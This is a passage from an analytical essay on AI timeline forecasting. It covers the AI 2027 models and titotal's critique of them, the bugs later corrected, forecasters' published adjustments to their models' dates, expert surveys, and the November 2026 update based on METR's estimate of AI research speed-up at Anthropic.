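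Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a calmer version of the case on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish easy calls, such as whether a technology is possible, from hard calls, such as when it will arrive. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have told it that the first one would be ready to test in six years. They want governments to act "from a position of uncertainty", because waiting for a reliable date could mean never acting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them work, expects the date to stay uncertain until superintelligence "is imminent, or until it already exists", according to MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*

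The history of the atomic bomb also offers an example against this view, in which a rough date was useful for a decision even though it was wrong. In July 1941 a British government committee known as MAUD estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The estimate was about a year and a half too early, but it showed the British and American governments that a bomb might arrive in time to affect the war, and the committee's report helped persuade the Americans to go ahead.

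Another complaint is that timelines lead people to make bad decisions. *Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post, describes people abandoning projects that might not reach their peak until 2029, then spending months looking for something faster and ending up with something worse. This is a good argument against headline dates but a poor one against probabilities. Suppose a project will finish at the start of 2029 and is worth 10 points if it finishes before the milestone arrives. The invented forecast gives it a 56% chance of being in time, so it is worth 5.6 points on average. A quicker project worth 5 points, finishing at the start of 2027, has a 92% chance and averages 4.6. Someone who had heard only "2027" might switch to the quicker project, even though the full forecast favors staying with the slower one.

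Forecasters may also have a strategic reason to stay silent. In the same discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. This is one person's recollection of a confidential event, but the worry is reasonable, because some readers would take a forecast of powerful AI by 2027 as a reason to invest rather than as a warning.

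### Probabilities without precedents

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) consider three ways to estimate a probability and reject each for human extinction caused by AI. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but AI-caused extinction has no similar past cases. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have no good reason to rely on here, because a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is little evidence of their skill with very rare events.

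Such skill is hard to measure. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. Under the first forecast, the chance of that result was 37%, and under the second it was 90%. A reader who trusted both forecasters equally at the start should now be 71% confident in the second, so a hundred questions are far from enough to settle a tenfold disagreement.

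This problem is less serious for timelines. A 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 isn't tiny, and people can check forecasts of easier milestones along the way. But the other two problems remain. Nobody has seen superhuman AI arrive, and no accepted theory turns today's test results into a date.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued again in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, and recommended policies that make society more resilient whatever happens. They also predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. That is a forecast of timing too, but readers can't tell from it whether a much faster transformation has a 2% or a 20% chance.

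### How much depended on one curve

The most detailed criticism of a published AI timeline came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes online as titotal. It examined the two models behind AI 2027's forecast of a Superhuman Coder (SC), mainly the simpler one, which extended a trend measured by METR.

METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasting model used an 80% success rate, started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, and typically assumed that the horizon would take four and a half months to double. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder (SC). Lifland's central estimate was 10 years of human work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

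The model gave a 45% chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then:

time for *n* doublings = T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With *T* at 4.5 and *r* at 0.9, this never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are needed. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, and after that the formula gives meaningless results.

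The table shows how much the shrinkage matters. It is based on a 2,000-hour working year and leaves out the further speed-up the model included once AI helps with research. That speed-up made all the model's dates earlier.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (exponential growth) | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% (the model's choice) | 29 | 37 |
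| 15% | 24 | 28 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference shifts the forecast by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the model's superexponential curve. The 10% figure therefore mattered more than almost anything else in the model, yet the original version treated it as exactly known and gave little argument for it. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a forum writer who admired titotal's critique says they had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

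METR's data had only 11 points, which weren't enough to settle when superhuman coding would arrive. Two accelerating curves that titotal fitted to them matched about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six such interpretations of the same data put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Stranger still, starting this curve from a much weaker AI, with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds in 2025 instead of 15 minutes, adds about 36 doublings but delays Lifland's threshold by only eight months. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued in the AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that this misuses the curve. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so a weaker AI should also start with slower doublings. With that change, the extra doublings would take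 about 160 years. This answers the nanosecond objection, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right rate.

### How much depended on intuition

The team preferred its other model, benchmarks and gaps, but titotal thought it was in many ways worse. The forecasters fitted a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human. They had to guess the highest score AI could ever reach, and chose a score a third above the best human's. When titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve implied that AI had almost stopped improving.

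The simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges, which the fitted curve informed but did not determine. The curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, whereas Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The model then added several gaps between passing the test and doing the real job, all estimated by judgement. The central estimates for these gaps totalled about two years, more than the roughly 18 months that the model allowed for the growth in time horizons.

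Running the simpler model backwards revealed an error in its multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. The multiplier started at about 1.1 and, in Lifland's version, reached 8.5 at the superhuman coder (SC) milestone. Extended back to 2022 with Jurkovic's settings, it fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI tools had been slowing researchers down. But Jurkovic had estimated that the tools of 2022–2024 made progress 3–30% faster.

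Lifland had meant the excess over 1 to grow steadily in percentage terms, but the code applied that growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to SC, the two versions differ a lot:

- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The mistake made AI research speed up much too soon. Correcting it alone moved the median for SC nine months later.

### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. After it fixed these and a few others the team had found itself, the simpler model's median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

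Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several other criticisms. The RE-Bench step added little and was there partly because they had run short of time, so they left it out of their next model. One of their arguments for superexponential growth was in fact an argument against it. A graph they had shared widely to compare new AI systems with AI 2027 had not come from either model, and the code that drew it had its own bug. They also added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add one in June because he worried that readers outside the forecasting community would conclude that the forecast was useless.

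But they rejected the conclusion that the model was bad. In a first reply in June, Lifland wrote that the two updated models had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027. Even someone certain that growth wasn't inherently superexponential would get more than 10% if they accepted the rest of the model. This is a fair defence of 2027 as a plausible year, but a weaker one of the original model, which had put the chance at 55%.

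They also argued that the 45% weight on the superexponential curve had been too low. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They thought the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, would carry over well between projects, which should make later doublings easier.

These arguments support some acceleration but don't establish how much. To estimate it, Lifland judged how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied. He got a reduction of about 7% per doubling when comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% when comparing weeks with years. He settled on a median of 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted past data badly. So titotal was right that the result rested heavily on intuition. The authors didn't really dispute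 that, but they disagreed that it made the forecast useless.

### How the question changes the answer

Asking many experts doesn't remove the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Katja Grace and co-authors ran in late 2023. All 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences, but their median dates for when AI could do every task and every occupation were 2047 and 2116, respectively.

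The 10% dates in these two forecasts, 2027 and 2037, are closer together than the 50% dates, but the gap is nearly as large in proportion to the wait. Asking about occupations instead of tasks lengthened the wait from four years to 14 at the 10% level, and from 24 years to 93 at the 50% level.

Respondents who estimated the chance of arrival within a given number of years implied later dates than those who named the year by which arrival would reach a given chance. Grace and co-authors combined the two kinds of answer, so even the 2047 figure depends partly on how many people received each version of the question.

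Questions about danger produced a similar inconsistency. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. A separate group was asked for the chance that a failure to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster.

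The dates people give also change quickly. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the community forecast on the website Metaculus for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. In Grace's surveys, the median date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the median date by which it could automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

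These changes over time are less damaging than the effects of wording, because a forecast may reasonably move after important news, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It clearly shouldn't move by decades because someone asked about occupations instead of tasks. This sensitivity to wording is a strong reason not to quote 2047 alone, but publishing only one of the two answers, or neither, would have hidden the inconsistency.

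### What readers infer from silence

People who refuse to name a date still say things that imply one. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a critic tried to infer Yudkowsky's forecast from his public record. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. In December 2022, he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Such a child would start kindergarten in about September 2028, so the critic generously read the tweet as a median of late 2028.

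The critic also thought it inconsistent for Yudkowsky to say only "I don't know" while calling people with a 2050 median fools. The critic argued that calling them fools would be very unfair if AGI arrived after 2037, so Yudkowsky must be confident that it will come sooner. The critic put the chance that AI capable of destroying humanity would arrive after 2037 at close to 50%.

Yudkowsky said that "I don't know" is better than "a bunch of wrong stuff". When he attacked Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, he told her that her timelines were too long, but only because he thought someone whose estimate he rejected could fairly ask in which direction it was wrong.

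Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He has said it didn't necessarily represent a strong view, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes him as offering the odds "albeit not totally seriously". The terms weaken it further as evidence. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who saw no danger could still have profited by investing the $100 at a higher return.

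In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky had acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to imply a median "well before 2050", which another participant took to mean something like 2040. Because he gave no date, readers were left with guesses ranging from 2028 to 2040, and he could reasonably reject any of them.

A published probability might also have shown that Yudkowsky disagreed with Cotra's report less than it sounded when he called its forecast nuts. The report gave a median of 2052 but also, by one participant's estimate, about a 25% chance by 2040. If Yudkowsky's median was 2040, he gave a 50% chance by that date. If AI arrives by then, a reader who had trusted the two equally would shift only modestly, to 67% trust in Yudkowsky.

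### Deciding without a number

The main reply to both kinds of sceptic is that people have to make decisions anyway. Lifland's example in the AI Futures Project response is whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. People who ignore AGI because it is speculative are acting as though it were far away, while those who avoid costly commitments because the future is uncertain are acting as though it might be near. The blogger Zvi made the same point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, writing that "you don't get to punt the decisions". He agreed with titotal that the model contained too little uncertainty, but thought the critique held the model to the standards of physics.

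titotal did offer an alternative, which was to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and won't "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong. Lifland agreed, but found the advice hard to follow without at least rough probabilities. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, which gives a 0.2% chance in the next two. It could also mean giving some weight to AI company staff who expect it very soon. Few plans suit both cases.

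Much of the remaining disagreement is about how precise a probability has to be. One participant in the debate over titotal's critique argued for using a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. On this view, if one option is better at some probabilities and worse at others, neither is required. The $2 billion precaution in the earlier example is worth its cost if the chance of arrival in time is above 20%. A range of 5–50% therefore leaves the choice open, but a range like Lifland's 25–40% supports the precaution because all of it is above 20%. Someone who distrusts single figures can still publish a range like this.

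Yudkowsky and Soares need a rough probability too. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and a halt has drawbacks every year it lasts. If they thought superintelligence was almost certainly a century away, they could hardly ask governments to begin the halt now. Their case depends on an early arrival being reasonably likely, though they don't need to know whether it will come in 2028 or 2035.

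### Whether a published number can be corrected

Publishing a model also lets other people find its errors. Because the AI Futures Project had released its code, titotal could see that the simulation didn't use the RE-Bench curve, and could run the model back to 2022 and find the impossible multiplier. Nobody can check an unwritten intuition this way. Such corrections can be large. In an example Kokotajlo gave, fixing some key estimates in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson moved the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

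But a correction may come too late. A forum participant disputed the idea that a poor model is better than none by citing *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 economics paper that politicians used to justify spending cuts. It reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP shrank by 0.1% a year on average. Several governments had already spent years cutting their budgets when, in 2013, other economists found a spreadsheet error and some questionable choices of data, and calculated growth of 2.2% instead.

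AI 2027's website had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. The critique appeared more than two months after launch, and the full reply took until December. The team says the story went viral, not the timelines model, and that is probably true. But the model was part of the team's public case that 2027 was plausible, and most of those first visitors probably never heard that the model's median had moved by more than two years.

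## How forecasters adjust their models, and whether the adjustments helped

Anyone who builds a model of AI progress should expect it to contain mistakes, including some, like those titotal found, that are discovered only after publication. Many forecasters therefore adjust the date their model gives to reach the date they actually believe, which is usually later. The AI Futures Project has often published both dates, so outsiders can see how its members chose their adjustments and, less clearly, whether the adjustments helped.

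Part of a cushion is usually for errors nobody has found yet, and part may be for a known bottleneck that the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland thought a shortage of data might slow AI down, especially if AI-generated data turned out to be a poor substitute, but the model assumed that progress on data would keep pace with progress on algorithms. Forecasters may also want to give some weight to other methods. For example, the AI Futures Project took the $20 billion or so that leading AI companies were earning a year and assumed it would keep growing about fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

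Adding a bottleneck that a model left out moves its forecast later, but correcting an unknown error could move the forecast in either direction. Lifland's instinct was that unknown errors mostly make models' dates too early. That is plausible for a long project, where more things can cause a delay than a speed-up, but it is an assumption about which mistakes modellers tend to make.

### What distrust of a model does to the dates

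Distrusting a model can make the median later even without that assumption. Suppose the invented team from earlier sections thinks there is an 80% chance that its model is sound. If it isn't, the team falls back on a much vaguer forecast, which adds only three percentage points to the chance of arrival each year. The final forecast is a weighted average of the two:

chance by a given date = 0.8 × model's chance + 0.2 × fallback's chance

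| | Model alone | With 20% on the fallback | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | Early February 2027 | Early March 2027 | 1 month |
| Median | Mid-2029 | May 2030 | 10 months |
| 75th percentile | August 2032 | October 2035 | Just over 3 years |

The early dates hardly change, because four-fifths of the forecast still comes from a model that gives early arrival a substantial probability. If the team had instead shifted the whole forecast ten months later, the 10th percentile would have moved to December 2027, and the team would have nearly ruled out the next two years just because it was unsure of its model.

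Lifland's December 2025 cushion looked more like the weighted average. It moved his median for an Automated Coder (AC) by about a year and a half but his 90th percentile by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo only widened his distribution. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

### The published adjustments

The table lists the main cases in which the project's members gave both a model's result and their own view, or at least the difference between the two.

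| Date | Forecaster and milestone | Model output | Final forecast | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, SC | 2027 or 2028, depending on the model | 2030 | The models might be confused or incomplete, and other methods pointed later |
| December 2025 | Lifland, AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, AC | Late 2029 | Same median, wider spread | Considerations on both sides |
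| January 2026 | Lifland, TED-AI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | The model left out automation of hardware research and of the wider economy |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, AC | – | One month earlier than the model | Progress at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead, AC by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | The model seemed too confident |
| November 2026 | All authors, SAR | February 2027 from the main model, July 2027 to mid-2028 from simpler ones | Likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |

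In April 2025, Lifland's forecast for a Superhuman Coder (SC) was 2030, later than the AI Futures Project's two models gave. In December 2025 he compared that forecast with a single model output of December 2028, while in January 2026 the project gave the two models' medians as 2027 and 2028. These accounts are compatible, because the simpler model's median was August 2027 with his settings and the December 2028 date presumably came from the other model, which the team preferred. If 2030 means the middle of that year, his adjustment added about a year and a half to the preferred model's date and nearly three years to the simpler model's.

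Part of that cushion was for unknown mistakes, and critics soon found some. After the corrections, the two models had medians of 2029 and 2030, close to Lifland's existing forecast. Because he had already allowed for such mistakes, he could have kept his forecast and reduced the cushion. Instead, in July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and new evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. That could still be reasonable, since finding several bugs is a reason to expect more, but the same errors may have moved his forecast twice, first when he allowed for unknown mistakes and again when critics found them.

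The two adjustments Lifland made at the turn of 2026 went in opposite directions. He moved the model's median for AC a year and a half later and its median for TED-AI a year and a half earlier, which cut the gap between them from about five and a half years to two and a half. He raised the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. He still thought unknown mistakes would tend to make this stage slower too, but he considered the automation missing from the model more important.

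### Judgement inside the model

Forecasters can also change a model's parameters, and readers who compare only the model's output with the final forecast won't see that adjustment. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also moved both men's TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. The changes came partly from new measurements, but both men also shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland.

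Kokotajlo made another change because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He had thought AI would need a time horizon of three years of human work to count as an Automated Coder, and he lowered this to one year. On a steady trend, the change removes:

log₂(3 ÷ 1) × 4 months ≈ 6 months

The six-month adjustment is larger than the one he made openly in August, but it appears in the record as part of the model output.

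By August the project had two more ways of estimating when AC would arrive. One used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the other used AI company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that both gave almost the same date as the time horizon method, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had worked separately. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

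Halstead, who published a first set of forecasts that month, thought the model was overconfident. Halstead lowered the probability of an Automated Coder (AC) by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second cut roughly doubles the probability of no AC by 2035.

Halstead used explicit rules to adjust the next stage, from AC to TED-AI. Each simulated run was randomly assigned a maximum length for this stage of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, because the model ignored the automation of hardware research. A quarter of the runs also got a minimum length of six months, in case real research has unavoidable steps that the model lacks. The numbers are guesses, but anyone with the code could apply the same rules, alter them and see how the dates change.

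### Medians that don't fit together

A reader of the August forecasts on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was December 2028, while his median for TED-AI was November 2028. The reader asked whether SAR had to come first.

An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should nearly always be able to do AI research. If every future with TED-AI by the end of November also has SAR by then, and TED-AI has a 50% chance by that date, SAR must have at least a 50% chance too, so its median can't be in December. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and AI research might be one of them, but Kokotajlo probably didn't mean to predict that.

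An error of one month hardly matters when the forecasts spread over decades, but it suggests how adjustments can go wrong. If a forecaster moves the distribution for each milestone separately, the milestones can end up out of order. Halstead's method avoids this by changing whole simulated runs, in each of which AC still comes before TED-AI.

The same reader found two dates for SAR under the coding uplift method on the project's website, June 2028 on one page and November 2028 on another. One page may have shown a run with median parameters and the other the median of the simulations. The project also described Lifland's AC median inconsistently, giving it as mid-2032 in its December post but saying in April that he had moved from early 2032.

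The reader also pointed out that Kokotajlo's modal year for TED-AI had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 had dropped from 25% to 23%. In the same update, Lifland and colleagues said their timelines had become "slightly shorter". Both can be true, because a median can move earlier while the chance of very early arrival falls. Another commenter fairly dismissed the two-point change as meaningless, but someone who followed only the modal year would have thought the forecast had moved a year later.

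### The METR estimate behind the November update

In early November METR published its estimate of how much faster AI was improving at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks its researchers had studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They relied mainly on an index that combines many test results into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecasts, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which simple arithmetic confirms:

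1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

When they reproduced the trends in AI 2027, that speed didn't arrive until about April 2027.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure was 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. If AI's share is still 80%, a figure of 1.4 means the speed due to AI is about 1.3 times the historical rate, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 means it is between 1.1 and 2.5 times. If the share is only 40%, the main estimate of 1.9 gives about 1.4 times.

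Outsiders can check the 1.9 much better than the 80%, because the curve of test scores is public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". So a large part of the November update depends on trusting METR's judgement, though METR was open about this.

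### From the estimate to a date

Less than three months before METR estimated a speed-up of 1.7, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. To get a new date, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing parameters and assumptions, selected only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, and recorded when SAR arrived in those runs. The median was February 2027.

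Filtering is a standard way to update a model on new evidence, but it assumes that the model is basically right and that reality happens to be one of its unusual runs. A surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that it badly underestimated automation, in which case a speed-up of 1.7 by November would have had a 30% chance. After seeing the speed-up, that person should put the chance that the model is wrong at no less than:

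(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

Lifland and colleagues did look for explanations of the model's failure, but described this analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

The filtered date also depends on which facts the runs have to match. In the typical surviving run, AI was as good as a median human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments by September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November had risen from a lower level in May, so the added requirement removed many of the most explosive ones.

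Simpler methods gave later dates. One assumed that AI would keep improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, and gave July or September 2027 for SAR. Extending the trend in the percentage of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that employees reported in their own work gave mid-2028. The forecasters' own medians reportedly ran from May to November 2027, which would be three to nine months later than the filtered model's date.

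They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought it "very unlikely" that these would undermine the main conclusions. Lifland had justified a smaller cushion in earlier updates by saying that the newer model was better tested, but this analysis had received much less testing.

### "Will happen in 2027 after all"

The title of the November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is much more definite than the forecasts in it.

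| Part of the update | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Title | An intelligence explosion in 2027, with no probability or condition |
| Forecast for SAR | Likely at some point in 2027, according to every author |
| Forecast for TED-AI | A 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Condition on both forecasts | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Filtered model | A median of February 2027 for SAR |
| Simpler models | July 2027 to mid-2028 for SAR |

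Assuming no slowdown could change whether SAR looks likely to arrive in 2027. Suppose an author gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving that year without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, so the claim that SAR "will likely arrive" holds only if there is no slowdown. The authors also used the post to call for a pause, so they hoped their condition would not be met.

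The title also names a different event, an intelligence explosion, which requires AI research to keep accelerating after AI takes it over. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the METR report moved him strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an explosion, which he still considered far from inevitable. AI labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. That counts against the most extreme views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. A simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues had listed among their methods, gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain the explosion.

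The TED-AI forecast is the closest thing to a probability for the title. An author at 65% could defend "looks like", but an author at 35% thinks TED-AI probably won't arrive until after 2027. The title's "after all" also suggests a return to an earlier prediction, yet no author's median was as early as 2027 when AI 2027 launched. By the following day, Lifland and colleagues had added a second line under the title, "Our timelines have shortened", which every author could have endorsed without qualification.

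### Two dissenters

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR in 2027 at "under 50%", but not far under. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to SAR arrived by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought much of the sudden change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months.

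Mowshowitz's disagreement with the project about SAR may be quite small, though the title doesn't show this. If he meant 45% and someone on the project meant 55%, one would call arrival in 2027 unlikely and the other likely, but a single outcome couldn't do much to show which forecast was better. Both would want governments to prepare for it.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later doubted that AI explained most of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main cause, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model Tadepalli cites, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing power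 would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli also distrusted the staff's own reports. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees said that AI had made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher, and only 1.10–1.12 times for AI progress overall. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect of AI at Anthropic is probably larger, partly because OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI rather than with none.

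These figures weaken the case for the 1.7, though they don't explain everything METR found. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which matches the estimate that includes other companies' models but is well below 1.9. Among the November methods, the filtered model assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so its February date depends on the 1.7. The extrapolation to July or September is less affected because it assumes only that the faster pace will continue, whatever the cause.

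Tadepalli's other main argument is about TED-AI. METR measured progress in AI research, but many people with long timelines think the difficulty comes afterwards, when AI has to master fields where data is scarce or success is hard to judge. The METR report gives them no reason to change their minds about that. This is probably the best reason to treat the 35–65% for TED-AI as less secure than the SAR forecast. But "I don't expect superintelligence in 2027" is compatible with a 35% chance of TED-AI, so the two pieces may partly agree here too, despite their opposing titles.

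### Whether the cushions helped

In December 2025 Lifland wrote "I'm glad I did" about the first time he set his forecast later than his model's. He thought his 2030 forecast for SC looked more accurate than the model's December 2028. But SC hadn't arrived, so he was comparing his old forecast with his current beliefs, which came largely from a new model that put SC at the end of 2031. In August 2026 he repeated the comment as a reason for setting his forecast later than the model's in that update too.

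By November, judging the forecasts the same way led to the opposite conclusion. A SAR must be able to do all of a company's coding, so someone who expects one in 2027 should also expect coding to be fully automated by then. SC is a somewhat more demanding coding milestone, but December 2028 now looks closer to correct than 2030. Even August 2027, the simpler model's forecast before its bugs were fixed, looks good. Fixing the bugs was still right, as the uncorrected model may have made up for missing one source of acceleration by exaggerating another.

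Lifland's December 2025 cushion looked too large sooner than that. By April 2026 his AC median was mid-2030, slightly earlier than the late-2030 date to which he had added the cushion four months before. As of November, his decision to put TED-AI earlier than the model did has held up better, as has Kokotajlo's one-month change. Halstead's cut to the chance of AC by January 2030 looks mistaken for now. If Tadepalli is right and progress slows, all these judgments could reverse again.

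Other forecasters' results also suggest that caution has recently made forecasts less accurate. The table lists some of the misses behind Todd's October 2026 finding that most forecasts had been too low.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
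| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd explains these misses by saying that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or return to the older, slower trend. Todd therefore often forecast something halfway between, but the faster trend continued. Todd rated AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts because events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but noted that it described a most likely case rather than a median. The AI 2027 team's medians, which were later than the scenario, would therefore have done worse on this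 comparison.

But these are mostly test scores and revenue, which are easier to forecast than the complete replacement of human researchers. Much of a cushion on AC or SAR allows for the difference between passing tests and doing the whole job, and Todd's comparison provides little evidence about that difference. Todd also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and so far it has. A forecaster could have been too cautious about test scores but still right to be cautious about their effects.

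### Why the record can't settle it

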